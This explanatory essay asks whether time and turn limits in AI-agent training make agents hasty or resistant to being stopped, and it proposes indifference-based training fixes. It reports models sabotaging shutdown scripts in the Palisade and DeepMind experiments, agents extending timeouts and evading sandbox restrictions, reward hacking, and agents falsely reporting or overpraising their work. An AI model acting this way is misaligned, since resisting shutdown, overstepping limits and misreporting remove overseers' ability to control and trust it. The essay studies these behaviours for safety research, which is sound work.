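The agents learned some ways to save steps that didn't require skipping work. The prompt encouraged them to combine several tool calls in one step. With a budget of ten steps, three of the budget-aware agents made about 1.9 calls per step, compared with about 1.5 to 1.6 when they had 32 steps. The agent trained only on task success made about one call per step with either budget. The budget-aware agents also generally spent more steps on difficult tasks, and they adjusted to budgets they hadn't seen in training.

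Agents that scored −1 for overspending generally stayed within the budget most reliably, but they solved fewer tasks within it than agents that scored 0 for overspending. Lamb and colleagues suggest that a large penalty makes an agent hesitant near the limit. Under this penalty, a failed attempt within budget scores higher than a success one step over, so an agent that is unsure how long the next step will take has a good reason to stop. This looks more like context anxiety than any other result with budget messages, but it came from the penalty for passing the limit, not from seeing the limit approach.

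### Episodes often get longer during training

If cut-offs generally taught agents to hurry, episodes should get shorter as training goes on. In three well-documented coding runs, they got longer.

In the DeepSWE run, Together AI found that the average number of steps rose while the average response got shorter. The agent seems to have become more selective about when to think at length, rather than more hurried. It often used around 2,000 tokens to work out where a bug was and how to fix it, but only 100 to 200 to scroll through a file or search for a word. It also learned to consider unusual inputs and to run the project's existing tests before submitting, which a hurried agent would probably skip.

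Song and colleagues' agent also took more turns as training progressed, and spent many of them editing code and running commands. Early on, it tended to keep revising its own tests instead of submitting, so an agent like this would benefit from a little more pressure to finish.

After Golubev and colleagues doubled the turn limit, their agent took more turns and submitted more often even on a fixed set of 50 problems, so the change wasn't simply due to harder training tasks. Success rose from 35.7% to 39.0% on the full set of 500 problems but hardly changed on two newer sets, going from 36.5% to 35.0% on one and from 31.2% to 31.7% on the other. The extra turns may therefore have helped only on some kinds of problem.

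These runs are good evidence that training with limits doesn't always make agents rush, but some scoring rules may still do so. Together AI masked its cut-off episodes, Song and colleagues gave half credit for correct unfinished work, and Golubev and colleagues reduced the penalty for each additional turn when they raised the limit. But in the run where Geng and colleagues gave cut-off episodes zero reward, the agent wrote less and less per turn until training collapsed.

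Shorter episodes aren't necessarily a sign of haste either. When Song and colleagues increased the number of examples their model imitated before reinforcement learning from zero to 60,000, the average episode shrank from about 115 turns to 94, while the share of problems solved rose from 6.2% to 57.8%. The agent needed fewer turns because it had become better at the work. The same could be true of the web agents and plasma-physics agents whose episodes got shorter during reinforcement learning.

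Average length is also a poor guide to what happens near the limit. An agent could test carefully for 100 turns and then rush the last ten. Sonnet 4.5 seems to have behaved somewhat like this. Cognition found that it checked its own work more than earlier models did, and Marcu quotes Scott Wu praising its ability to test its own code. But it took shortcuts when it judged that its context was running out.

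### Telling pacing from haste

Skipping a test can be sensible when time is short. Suppose an agent has a patch with a 60% chance of being correct. If it runs the tests and fixes what they reveal, the chance rises to 80%, but there is a risk r that it reaches the limit before it can submit. If a cut-off earns nothing, testing first is better when

0.8 × (1 − r) > 0.6

which holds when r is below 25%. If the real risk is 40%, testing first succeeds only 48% of the time, so the agent should submit now. If the real risk is 5%, testing first succeeds 76% of the time, and skipping the tests is harmful haste.

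An agent might skip the tests because it estimates the risk of being cut off at 40% when it is really 5%. Better information about the remaining budget should fix that, much as the larger apparent window did for Sonnet 4.5. But an agent might also skip the tests when it knows it has plenty of room, because training has made it hurry whenever an episode gets long, and a more accurate counter wouldn't change that.

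False claims of completion are different, because a limit never justifies them. An agent with no time to run the tests can submit its patch and say that it is untested. The usual coding reward doesn't encourage this, since it depends only on whether the patch passes.

Lamb and colleagues use two measures that only partly distinguish pacing from haste. *Compliance* is the probability that an agent finishes within its budget when nothing forces it to stop. *Budget utility* is the probability that it does so and also solves the task. An agent that gives up on its first turn has perfect compliance and zero utility. It is therefore a warning sign when a change raises compliance but lowers utility, as the −1 penalty often did compared with a score of 0. Neither measure shows whether the agent skipped tests or misreported its work.

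A more direct test could use the replay method from *BAGEN*. Researchers would save an episode at a point where the agent has written a patch but not tested it, then continue from there in many copies, varying the number of turns left. Suppose testing and fixing the patch usually takes about eight turns. Some copies would have 100 turns left, some 30 and some ten, and the agent would see the correct number. Other copies would also have ten turns left, but the agent would not be told. For each copy, they would record whether the agent ran the tests, whether the patch passed the hidden tests, and whether the agent's final description matched the log.

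An agent that skips the tests with 30 turns left is hurrying unnecessarily. If agents told they have ten turns left solve more tasks than agents that aren't told, the message helps them pace themselves. To find out whether training cut-offs cause the haste, researchers could run the same experiment on two agents whose training differed only in how it scored cut-offs.

The copies with 100 turns left are needed to tell whether an agent that falsely reports success with three turns left was hurrying, because agents also stop early and overstate their success when no limit is near. Liu and colleagues' agents often gave up with most of their searches unused. Anthropic found that agents tend to praise their own work confidently even when it is plainly mediocre, and that Claude, when checking an application, sometimes found a real fault and then talked itself into approving the work anyway.

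## Do cut-offs teach agents to resist being stopped?

The claim that cut-offs teach agents to resist stop requests assumes that agents treat a limit as something they can change, that training rewards them for changing it, and that they carry this habit over to stop requests from people. A few agents have tried to change a limit, but there is much less evidence that training rewarded this. Apparently no published experiment has varied the cut-offs in a language-model agent's training and then tested its response to stop requests. Researchers have shown that some finished models disable a shutdown mechanism to complete a task, but they disagree about why.

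### Agents that tried to change a limit

The best-known case, from 2024, involves The AI Scientist, a system built by Sakana AI that uses language models to carry out research on its own. Some of its experiments hit a timeout. Sakana AI wrote in a blog post, quoted in Slashdot's *Research AI Model Unexpectedly Modified Its Own Code To Extend Runtime*, that instead of making the code faster, the system "simply tried to modify its own code to extend the timeout period".

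Cut-offs in training probably didn't cause this. The AI Scientist ran on existing language models, and hitting the timeout did not update them. The system also wasted resources in other ways. *Danger, AI Scientist, Danger* quotes two other incidents from Sakana AI's paper: the system kept launching new copies of its program until a person intervened, and it saved nearly a terabyte of intermediate results. The edit may not have worked either. In the code Sakana AI released, a separate program enforces the timeout, and the system apparently can't modify it. The system seems to have edited its own experiment script, which it was supposed to edit.

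Later reports describe more capable agents getting around other kinds of restriction. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model trained to work for very long periods, which often kept trying and looked for ways around restrictions in its sandbox. Earlier models would stop and return to the user. OpenAI paused internal access to the model and restored it after adding safeguards. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos Preview System Card* (2026) describes rare cases in which the model took reckless measures to complete a difficult task. Both reports support the idea that an agent may treat a restriction as an obstacle to finishing its task, although neither is specifically about time or turn limits.

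Many agents stop before their time runs out. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026) tested two agents on long research projects and let them check their remaining tokens, computing budget and time whenever they liked. Both finished with more than half of their budget for model calls unspent. One declared its project complete seven hours before the deadline, shortly after its own automated reviewer had rejected the work again. In *OWE-Bench* (2026), a benchmark of long engineering tasks, two Claude models also stopped on their own. With a four-hour limit, Claude Opus often stopped work on an aircraft design after about an hour. OpenAI's Astra worked up to the limit, which helped when time was short, but using all the allowed time is different from trying to get more.

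An agent that stops before reaching its limit gains nothing from a longer one. It has an incentive to extend the limit only if it would otherwise keep working past that point and can change the limit.

### Does training reward changing a limit?

Training can reinforce tampering with a limit only if the agent can affect the limit and gets a higher reward when it does. Many limits don't meet the first condition. In *AGIBenchmark* (2026), for example, a separate program counts every request to the model and refuses any that would exceed the allowance. By contrast, *How Much Can Language Models Gain from Test-Time Computation?* (2026) describes a test setup that enforces a limit of 1,800 seconds per command from inside the agent's own container. An agent with enough control over its container might be able to interfere with that limit. Both examples are evaluations, but NVIDIA's command filter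 suggests that training systems have similar weak points.

*When Agents Prefer Hacking to Failure* describes a coding test designed to tempt an agent to cheat. The agent writes a sorting function that has to run within a time limit, and it can edit the test files as well as its own code. The researchers can shrink the limit to 0.1 milliseconds, which no honest solution can meet. The limit applies to the function's running time rather than the agent's working time, but an agent can gain from changing either.

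Suppose a developer used this task for training and graded each attempt with the test files the agent had left behind. If one attempt in a group of eight raised the limit and passed, it would have an advantage of +0.875, while the seven honest attempts would have −0.125 each. Training would strongly favour the tampering. If the developer graded the attempts with clean test files, all eight would fail and the agent would learn nothing from them. Amazon's trainer runs the tests in a fresh sandbox, which is roughly the second approach.

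Real training environments sometimes reward bad behaviour. Anthropic wrote in 2026 that it had renewed its efforts to fix and remove environments that "incentivize misaligned behaviors", and that reducing reward hacking (getting a high score in a way the designers didn't intend) becomes harder as models advance. It didn't say whether any of these environments involved limits. There appears to be no published case of an agent that extended its own limit in training and earned more reward for it.

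Training rewards ways of avoiding a cut-off that don't involve tampering, such as shortening outputs or submitting sooner. An agent could therefore learn that an episode is worthless if it ends too early. This lesson could carry over to stop requests, since a person who stops the agent also prevents it from finishing.

### Palisade's shutdown experiments

In July 2025 Palisade Research, a group that studies dangerous AI behaviour, published *Shutdown Resistance in Reasoning Models*. The researchers gave each model a set of simple maths problems in a sandbox. Partway through, the model received a notice that requesting the next problem would cause the computer to shut down. The model could let this happen and leave the set unfinished, or disable the shutdown program and continue.

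Most of the resistance came from OpenAI's reasoning models, which learn through reinforcement learning to work through a problem at length before answering. The researchers then changed the instructions to find out what mattered:

| What the model was told | Result |
|---|---|
| Nothing about allowing shutdown | o3 sabotaged the shutdown in 79 of 100 runs |
| "Allow yourself to be shut down" | Three OpenAI models still sabotaged it in some runs; Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Pro always complied |
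| The same, even if the task is unfinished | codex-mini prevented the shutdown in 47% of runs |
| To allow shutdown, but in the system prompt instead of the user's message | More sabotage |
| To allow "the machine" to shut down, instead of "yourself" | Less sabotage by o3, no decrease for the other models |
| That it would never run again after the shutdown | Substantially more sabotage by every model tested |

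Grok 3, Claude 4 Sonnet and Claude 4 Opus never resisted shutdown, whether or not the prompt told them to allow it. This would be surprising if cut-offs in training reliably caused resistance, because their developers presumably used limits too. The developers may have scored cut-offs differently or added other training that prevented the behaviour.

When the researchers asked the models what they had done, many admitted to the sabotage and said they had needed to finish the task. These explanations are weak evidence, because some models also claimed they had been told to override the shutdown, when they had been told not to.

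Later versions of the experiment had similar results. According to *The Law of Stop*, Schlatter and colleagues at Palisade Research ran more than 100,000 trials on thirteen models, and some models sabotaged the shutdown in up to 97% of runs despite an explicit instruction to allow it. In February 2026, Palisade reported a version with a robot. In simulated trials, explicit instructions to allow shutdown again reduced resistance but did not eliminate it.

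### Were the instructions unclear?

Rajamanoharan and Nanda replied in Google DeepMind's *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?* (2025) that the models were mostly confused about which instruction took priority. The user had asked for answers to all the problems, and letting the computer shut down made that impossible. They built a similar test for Gemini 2.5 Pro and counted how often it responded to the shutdown notice by immediately asking for the next problem, the request that triggered the shutdown. Each row of the table covers 1,000 episodes.

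| What Gemini 2.5 Pro was told | Complied immediately |
|---|---|
| Nothing in advance about shutdown | 7% |
| It might get a shutdown notice and must comply | 84% |
| Shutdown takes precedence over all other instructions, and it should keep asking for the next problem | 100% |
| The same, but the shutdown will also wipe the model and replace it with a newer one | 100% |
| To shut down, but only after submitting its answers | 100% |

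The clearer instructions also ended the resistance in o3 and o4-mini, each tested in 500 episodes. In a separate replication, BlueDot's *Shutdown Resistance Revisited*, o4-mini sabotaged the shutdown in about 15% of 100 runs with Palisade's prompt and in none of 100 with Google DeepMind's. Palisade had measured a sabotage rate of 23.4% for the same model, but with only 100 runs the difference could easily be chance. Zero sabotage in 100 runs is compatible with a true rate of up to about 3%, and zero in 1,000 with up to about 0.3%.

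The 7% compliance rate makes Gemini look more defiant than it was. Google DeepMind counted any response other than immediately asking for the next problem as non-compliance, while Palisade counted only successful interference with the shutdown. In the first condition, Gemini often tried to submit its answers early or save its results, as most people would if told their computer was about to shut down.

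Some of the improvement may also come from telling the model exactly what to do. Google DeepMind noticed that the model sometimes did nothing after the notice, treating this as the way to accept a shutdown. The clearer prompt therefore told the model to keep asking for problems, in addition to stating which instruction took priority, so the experiment doesn't separate the effects of the two changes.

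Unclear instructions can't be the whole explanation. The user's instruction in the second row is fairly easy to understand, since a shutdown notice in the middle of a maths test would interrupt the test. Palisade also tried a prompt stating that allowing the shutdown took priority over "literally any other instruction", and OpenAI's models still often disabled the shutdown program. Google DeepMind tested Palisade's clearer prompts in its own environment and found that they worked less well than the prompts it had written itself. The exact wording seems to matter more than it should for a safety-critical instruction.

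Others answer the reply by accepting the results but questioning what they show. One commenter on Google DeepMind's post argued that a model might recognise that staying on helps it finish a task and still obey an explicit instruction to shut down, because following the instruction takes priority. The danger would then come from situations that nobody had thought to cover in the prompt. Another commenter distinguished between staying on to finish the current task and a learned tendency towards self-preservation in general. On this view, the experiments show only the first, which is enough to explain the results.

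Despite their dispute, Google DeepMind and Palisade's researchers both think the models were trying to finish the task. Google DeepMind was mainly arguing against a survival drive, and Palisade's researchers wrote in the comments on their own post that they mostly didn't consider this a good explanation either.

The cut-off hypothesis doesn't require a survival drive either. An agent that has learned to avoid unrewarded endings should resist a shutdown while its work is unfinished and accept one after submitting, which is the pattern Google DeepMind found. But an agent that has only learned to finish its tasks would behave the same way.

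A commenter on *Shutdown Resistance in Reasoning Models* came closest to testing the role of reward. The commenter suspected that the models were acting as if a hidden training program would grade them at the end, and wrote a prompt describing such a grading scheme. The model would earn points for the user's task unless it was notified of a shutdown, in which case it could earn points only if the shutdown happened. Under this prompt, warning the model that it would never run again did not noticeably increase resistance, although the same warning had increased it in Palisade's tests.

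This result fits the idea that the models act on an expected reward. But the commenter had refined the prompt using two of the tested models, and describing the grading scheme also makes the instructions clearer. The test doesn't show whether any expectation of a grade comes from earlier cut-offs or simply from being rewarded for correct answers.

### Which stop requests agents disobey

If agents confuse stop requests with training limits, they should fail to stop most often when the request resembles a limit. Biyani and colleagues' results can be used to check this, because their six stop requests include both a warning that 95% of the token budget is gone and an emergency halt ordered by a human overseer. In their main tests, the agent could check a signature. They also ran the requests without signatures on 50 tasks from each of two coding benchmarks, and the table shows how often the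 seven models failed to stop in those runs.

| Request without a signature | SWE-bench Verified | Terminal-Bench 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Token budget is nearly used up | 20.6% | 31.1% |
| Human overseer orders a halt | 0.9% | 3.1% |

The large gap suggests that something about budgets makes agents continue. Training with token limits may be a cause, because an agent that learned to submit before running out might take the message as a warning to hurry. A simpler explanation is that a budget that is 95% used still has 5% left, so the stated reason for stopping seems to leave room for a little more work.

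The agents nearly always stopped when the request mentioned a human overseer and an emergency. This is evidence against the idea that limits teach agents to resist people, because agents that had learned to avoid every early ending should have resisted this request too. However, the two requests differ in too many ways to show which detail mattered.

Signatures made some models much more likely to stop. On Terminal-Bench 2, Claude Fable 5 failed to stop in 23.0% of cases without the signature system and in none with it. Kimi K3 fell from 29.1% to 3.9%, and Qwen 3.8 27B from 47.5% to 11.7%. Much of the non-compliance may have come from doubt about who had sent the request. Such doubt can be useful against fake requests. When Biyani and colleagues hid fake stop requests in files that the agents had to read, Gemini 3.1 Pro obeyed 26 of 32, while Fable 5 obeyed one and Qwen none.

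Agents sometimes ignore a request to stop for reasons other than doubt about the sender. On SWE-chat, a set of recorded conversations between developers and coding agents, models failed to stop in 1.4% of the tests with signatures. In 60.8% of those failures, the agent had confirmed that the request was genuine. Some agents said the task came first, and others said they had nearly finished. Under the signature system, models disobeyed least when the request said the task had been cancelled and nobody would use their changes. This suggests that agents continue partly because they think their work is still worth finishing.

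If agents continue because they want to collect a reward, they might be expected to disobey more often near the end of the work. On SWE-bench, the rate of disobedience rose from 0.3% at the start of the recorded session to 1.2% at the end. On Terminal-Bench it peaked around the middle and then fell, and on SWE-chat it stayed about the same. But Biyani and colleagues measured position by the number of messages, so the work wasn't always almost done at the end of a session.

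Most failures to stop were also fairly passive. Without signatures, the agent kept working on the task in 77% of the non-compliant responses and neither refused the request nor asked for a delay. An agent could do this because it has decided to resist or because it has paid little attention to the message.

Munirathinam (2026), in *Will the Agent Recuse, and Will It Stop?*, separated these possibilities more clearly. He asked agents to check the health of a server and sent them a halt request after their first or second command. GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini did not stop in any of 40 trials, and ran about 2.5 more commands on average. They never mentioned the request when it appeared in a command's output, but when it arrived as a message in the conversation, they acknowledged it every time and still continued. Gemini 2.5 Flash stopped in 80% of trials.

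The two OpenAI models date from 2024, before OpenAI released its reasoning models, so long training episodes with turn limits probably don't explain their behaviour. They were much more willing to decline a task at the beginning. When the server announced that it didn't allow automated agents, GPT-4o-mini always withdrew and GPT-4o usually did. Models seem to continue with work they have already started even without agent training that involves frequent cut-offs.

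### The case for transfer

The main argument for transfer from cut-offs to stop requests is that the two have similar consequences. Both end the agent's work before it is finished, and under outcome reward both would leave the agent unrewarded. Because language models generalise, an agent that has learned to avoid unrewarded endings could also try to avoid being stopped on request, even if it never encountered a stop request in training.

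Thorstad explains a theoretical argument, made by Krakovna and Kramar in 2023, that training on its own leaves room for shutdown avoidance. An agent sees only some situations during training, and many reward functions would lead to the same successful behaviour in those situations. Krakovna and Kramar assume that the agent is equally likely to learn any of these functions. They then construct a new situation in which shutdown is possible and most of the functions favour avoiding it. An agent that behaved perfectly in training would therefore probably avoid shutdown in the new situation.

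This argument applies to agents trained with or without cut-offs, so it supports the general worry that agents will resist being stopped more than the claim that cut-offs cause this. It also depends heavily on the assumption that every reward function is equally likely. Training might instead favour simple rules such as "do what the user asks", which would lead an agent to stop when asked.

Experiments on other bad habits show that they can spread in ways that ordinary tests miss. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), researchers trained GPT-4o on examples of reward hacking in coding tasks. The model still scored 0% on their main test of misaligned behaviour in other settings. But a pattern of internal activity that they associated with a "toxic persona" became stronger than in a comparison model, which they describe as a possible early warning. Training that rewards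 agents for getting around limits might have a similar hidden effect, but GPT-4o's 0% score is a reason not to assume that one bad coding habit turns into general defiance.

### The case against transfer

Unlike a stop request, a cut-off usually leaves the agent no turn in which to react. One sign of a timeout listed in *Harbor Adapters and Harbor-Index* (2026) is a last message that announces an action which never happens, such as "let me run...". The agent wrote that message as an ordinary step in its work. The cut-off therefore can't teach the agent to argue with an overseer or disable a shutdown program, because the agent did neither.

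A stop request, unlike a silent timeout, calls for a response. But models learn how to respond to messages much more directly from being trained to follow instructions than from timeouts. An agent might become anxious about long episodes, as Claude Sonnet 4.5 seemed to near its context limit, and still stop as soon as someone asked.

Agents usually avoid a cut-off by submitting early or using fewer tokens. Both make the episode end sooner, so they also differ from resistance. An agent that overapplied this lesson would tend to stop too early, as the research agents with unused budgets did, and would be unlikely to try to get more time.

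It is more plausible that cut-offs teach agents to resist being stopped when the agent can see a limit approaching and can postpone it. A warning that 5% of the tokens remain resembles a stop request much more than a silent timeout does. If the agent can also extend the limit and collect the reward, training would reinforce behavior close to resistance. Such environments may be uncommon, but even a few could matter if the model learned a general strategy from them.

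### Agents may learn to hand over their work

Limits could instead make agents easier to stop. Forced submission gives the agent a reason to keep its work in a usable state, and reduces what the agent loses if it is stopped early.

Suppose an agent's current patch has a 60% chance of passing the tests, and more work would raise this to 80%. Suppose the agent also acts as if training would score stopping on request like a cut-off. If cut-offs earn nothing, continuing is worth 0.8 and stopping is worth 0. If the trainer instead multiplies the grade of unfinished work by 0.8, stopping is worth 0.48, and the advantage of continuing falls to 0.32. The agent still has a reason to continue, but it is much weaker and shrinks further as the patch improves.

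Some behaviour in the shutdown tests looks like an attempt to hand over work. Gemini tried to save or submit its answers when it learned that the computer would shut down. In a test by Biyani and colleagues, Kimi K3 confirmed that a scheduled shutdown was genuine and then asked to postpone it because its fix was "complete and unsubmitted". This would make sense for an agent whose training counted only submitted work. Forced submission might reduce such delays, since the agent would get most of the credit without having to submit the work.

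Whether a one-step delay is acceptable depends on why the operator wants the agent to stop. If the operator needs the computer for something else, saving a finished patch first is helpful. If the agent is about to delete a database, even one more command may be too many. An agent that has learned to hand over its work at a deadline could therefore respond well to most stop requests but badly to the most urgent ones.

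### Causes that the experiments can't separate

The main alternative explanation is a general reward for finishing tasks. An agent rewarded for correct answers would learn to keep working until it had one, even if no training episode ever reached a limit, and a shutdown would still prevent it from getting one. Cut-offs add many examples of unfinished work earning nothing, but wrong answers and early submissions already teach the agent that it needs to solve the task. The experiments by Palisade, Google DeepMind, Biyani and Munirathinam all tested models after training, so they cannot show how much cut-offs contributed.

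Other kinds of training could also affect whether agents resist being stopped. *Guarded Gradient-Based Activation Steering of Shutdown Responses in Qwen3.5-0.8B* (2026) cites a 2023 study by Perez and colleagues, in which models expressed a stronger preference for avoiding shutdown after more reinforcement learning from human feedback. This method rewards answers that people prefer, and at the time it mostly involved short conversations, not long tasks with turn limits. But a model that says in a questionnaire that it wants to avoid shutdown may not act to prevent it.

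Models may also be imitating people or fictional machines. Fortune (2026) describes research at the University of California in which models acted to protect other models from shutdown. The researchers suggest the models may have picked this up from human writing about protecting others. An agent's own cut-offs are a poor explanation for this behaviour, because keeping another model running wouldn't normally earn the agent any reward.

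In some experiments, the model may interpret the shutdown as part of a puzzle. Google DeepMind found that when Gemini had no advance instruction about shutdown, it considered this possibility in 33% of the episodes in which it failed to comply. With the instruction, it did so in 89% of them. Failures were much rarer with the instruction, so these cases fell from about 31% of all episodes to 14%. But in most of the remaining failures Gemini suspected a puzzle, so they are a poor guide to what it would do if it took the shutdown seriously.

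On long tasks, an agent may also forget or neglect an instruction it received hours earlier. OpenAI found that its models became worse at remembering instructions as episodes grew longer, and that training them to remember helped keep their behaviour aligned. An agent that breaks a rule about stopping because it has forgotten the rule needs different training from one that remembers it and continues anyway.

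Telling a model to behave doesn't reliably separate these causes either. MIRI's *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (2026) reproduces a test in which reward hacking occurred in 80% of attempts with the original prompt and 95% when the prompt asked the model to use only methods that the task's designer probably intended. So a model may understand a clear instruction and still disobey it, or follow the instruction and still have the underlying tendency.

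The missing experiment would train several copies of the same model on the same tasks, changing only the limits. One copy would have generous limits that it almost never reached. A second would have tight limits and get zero reward when cut off, and a third would have the same tight limits but be forced to submit its work when it reached them. A fourth could have the same setup as the second, plus a visible countdown. The researchers would then give all four copies the same stop requests, in the middle of a task and after they had submitted their work.

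If the copy with generous limits resisted as often as the copy with tight limits and zero reward, the general reward for finishing would be the likely cause. If tight limits increased resistance and forced submission removed the increase, that would be good evidence that the scoring of cut-offs caused it. The countdown would show whether agents have to see a limit coming for it to affect how they respond to people.

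The training tasks would also need to avoid directly teaching the copies how to respond to stop requests. *Mass Producing Training Data with Surprising Side Effects* (2026) studies resistance to shutdown, among other side effects, and lists 32 forbidden words and phrases for that behaviour, including "shutdown", "turn off" and "survival". A similar filter would help here. If none of the training tasks mentioned shutdown and the copies still responded differently to stop requests, the researchers could be more confident that the difference came from the limits.

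## Ways to train under limits without penalising the stop

An agent has no reason to seek or avoid a cut-off if it values being cut off exactly as much as carrying on. Armstrong (2010) illustrates this idea in *Utility indifference* with a person who has a finger on a detonator, ready to blow up an AI at the first sign of betrayal. A capable AI that planned to misbehave would first take control of the explosives, unless it valued being blown up as highly as carrying on. In that case, the extra step would only complicate its plan.

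To produce this indifference, Armstrong compares possible worlds that share a history up to the moment when the explosives either go off or don't. In each world where they go off, the AI's utility u becomes

v = u − U₁ + U₀

where U₁ is the average utility of the worlds with that history in which the explosives go off, and U₀ is the average for those in which they don't. After this change both averages equal U₀, so the AI gains nothing by changing the odds. The designers need access to the utility function but don't have to understand what the AI wants.

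A training episode normally earns no reward after a cut-off, so U₁ is 0 and the compensation is the reward the agent could expect from carrying on. Bootstrapping gives the agent an estimate of this amount. Masking in effect gives it the baseline, which is the same however well the episode was going.

Suppose the baseline is 0.5 and a limit ends two episodes. In the promising one, more work would raise the patch's chance of passing from 60% to 80%, and in the failing one from 10% to 20%.

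| How the trainer scores the cut-off | Worth in the promising episode | Worth in the failing episode |
|---|---|---|
| Zero reward | 0 | 0 |
| Forced submission at 0.5 | 0.30 | 0.05 |
| Masking | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Bootstrapping with an accurate estimate | 0.80 | 0.20 |
| *For comparison: no cut-off* | 0.80 | 0.20 |

With masking, being stopped leaves the agent 0.3 worse off in the promising episode and 0.3 better off in the failing one. With forced submission, the agent would always do better by carrying on, but the method needs no estimate of future reward. Only bootstrapping makes the agent indifferent between stopping and carrying on in both episodes.

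The same holds for the earlier example with a 1% risk of a crash at every step. Under zero reward, removing the risk raised the value of the long plan from 0.44 to 0.76. With masking and a baseline of 0.5, removing the risk raises the value from 0.66 to 0.79. With accurate bootstrapping, the long plan is worth 0.8 with or without the risk, so the agent has no reason to tamper with it. The agent also has no reason to hurry, since the short plan is worth only 0.6.

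Removing the penalty also removes some of the pressure to be brief. *Skywork Open Reasoner 1 Technical Report* (2025) describes maths training in which an 8K-token limit initially cut off about 40% of answers. The developers tried several kinds of masking but preferred to give these answers a negative advantage, which saved tokens and preserved the model's ability to improve in later stages. With one kind of masking, accuracy among the *finished* answers kept rising, as the derivation for masking would predict. A developer who wants short episodes could instead subtract a small amount of reward for every turn and still bootstrap at the limit, which would encourage the agent to finish quickly without adding a special penalty for being cut off.

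### When the estimate is wrong

Bootstrapping depends on an accurate value estimate. Suppose the real chance of success at the cut-off is 0.8. If the estimate is 0.9, the agent gets more reward for running out of turns than it would get, on average, for continuing to the end. If the estimate is 0.5, the agent loses 0.3 at every cut-off and again has a reason to avoid them.

An agent might also learn to influence the estimate. Hidden tests grade a submitted patch, but a value model would have to score an unfinished one from the text of the episode, so an agent could raise its score by writing "all tests now pass" before it runs out of turns.

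Bootstrapping at the limit can also preserve wrong value estimates when an agent is stuck in a loop. When γ is 1 and no reward arrives along the way, the bootstrapping target for each step in the loop is just the estimate for the next step. Any value shared by all the steps satisfies this, including one that is too high. If the limit always ends the loop and the trainer always bootstraps there, no real outcome corrects the error. Letting a sample of cut-off episodes run until the agent submits would fix this, but it would add some long and mostly unsuccessful episodes.

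The estimate of future reward should also reflect what the current agent would achieve, as it does in bootstrapping. Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017), in *'Indifference' methods for managing agent rewards*, define a one-off corrective reward for an agent that switches from one goal to another. For an agent that maximises reward, the correction includes the value of the *best possible* continuation. This equals the value of a perfect agent's own continuation, but a half-trained agent may succeed 30% of the time on a task where the best policy would succeed 90% of the time. If success earns a reward of 1, giving this agent 0.9 when it reaches the limit would teach it to run out of turns.

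Compensating an agent for a stop can fail if its expected reward is estimated too late, even if the estimate is correct. *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (2017), which analyses agents that learn a person's goals while assisting them, considers giving an agent whatever reward it expects once it has reached the shutdown button. The agent may still have a reason to route around the button. For example, if a warning makes a coding agent close its programs, its chance of success might fall from 0.8 to 0.5 before the stop arrives. A reward of 0.5 at the stop leaves the agent with a reason to avoid the warning. The paper suggests giving the reward the agent would have expected if it had avoided the shutdown. The problem hardly arises for a turn limit that comes without warning, but it could for a stop request.

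*Truncated Proximal Policy Optimization* (2025) uses a value model to compute advantages from a language model's unfinished answers, so that training needn't wait for the longest ones. It assumes that the estimated value changes little at the point where the text breaks off. It also gives less weight to changes in value further ahead of each token, so the break mainly affects the last part of the text. A setting λ controls how many later tokens substantially affect each token's advantage, roughly 1/(1 − λγ). With γ = 1 and λ = 0.95, that would be 20 tokens, but the decision that made a software repair fail may lie thousands of tokens back. The system shows that bootstrapping is feasible for language models, but not that its estimates would be good enough for coding agents.

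### Agents that don't care how long they run

Compensation is meant to make stopping and continuing equally valuable. *Towards shutdownable agents via stochastic choice* (Thornley, Roman and colleagues, 2024) instead proposes training agents to have no preference between episodes of different lengths, while still preferring, among episodes of the same length, those in which they do better. An agent counts as preferring an option if it reliably chooses it, and as lacking a preference if it chooses at random. The ideal agent therefore picks a length at random and then does as well as it can in the time available.

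To train this, the researchers run the agent through the same situation many times and reduce the reward for lengths it has already chosen often. The agent can't observe or remember its earlier choices, so it can't simply alternate. Cullen, Garland and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Shutdownable Agents*, give the reward for collecting a coin of value c in run number i as

λ^(a − (i − 1)/k) × c/m

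Here λ is a constant between 0 and 1, different from the λ above. The number of available lengths is k, a is how often the agent has already chosen this length, and m is the most it could collect in an episode of this length.

In one of their small grid worlds, the agent can reach a coin worth 2 before it shuts down. If it first presses a button that delays shutdown, it can reach a coin worth 4. Suppose it pressed the button in both of its first two runs, and λ is 0.9. Ignoring any discount for time, its third run would earn the following:

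| Choice in the third run | Multiplier | c/m | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short episode, coin worth 2 | 0.9⁻¹ = 1.11 | 2/2 | 1.11 |
| Long episode, coin worth 4 | 0.9¹ = 0.90 | 4/4 | 0.90 |
| Long episode, coin worth 2 | 0.9¹ = 0.90 | 2/4 | 0.45 |

Dividing by m removes the advantage of the longer episode, and the multiplier is larger for the length chosen less often. Over the 32 runs Cullen and colleagues use, an agent that always pressed the button would earn about 15.9, while one that pressed it at random half the time would earn about 32.7.

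The random agent collects fewer coins, though, averaging 96 compared with 128 for an agent that always presses the button. Thorstad objects that this loss can grow without limit, because the agent keeps choosing at random however valuable the longer episode becomes. With two lengths, the agent never loses more than half of the available total, but that is still a lot. A coding agent trained to submit at random after either 20 or 60 turns would be a poor product. The method makes more sense when the episode's length depends on something other than when the agent submits, such as whether it tries to extend a limit.

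Its defenders care most about situations where the agent can only influence the odds of a stop. Suppose a short episode would be worth 2 and a long one 10, with equal chances, for an average of 6. With some effort, the agent could make the long episode 90% likely, but this would reduce the values to 1 and 9. The average would still rise to 8.2, so an ordinary maximiser makes the effort. A neutral agent doesn't, because the effort leaves it worse off at each length. Thornley has proved that the same-length rule, together with some other conditions, implies this kind of neutrality.

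Experiments partly support the idea. A newer online version of *Towards shutdownable agents* trained two language models, each with about 8 billion parameters, on 2,048 multiple-choice prompts. It then tested, on prompts unlike those in training, whether the models would give something up to delay shutdown.

| Model | Average probability of paying to delay shutdown, before | After |
|---|---|---|
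| Qwen3-8B | 62% | 30% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 42% | 23% |

The share of prompts on which paying was the most likely choice fell from more than half to about 1% or less. But a fully neutral model would never pay, and the Llama model also became reluctant to delay shutdown when doing so was better at every length. In an earlier experiment, a smaller Llama model could influence a human overseer, and training cut how often it did so from 91% to 47%. All these models chose from listed options, which is very different from running commands for a hundred turns. The researchers plan to test agents on Terminal-Bench next.

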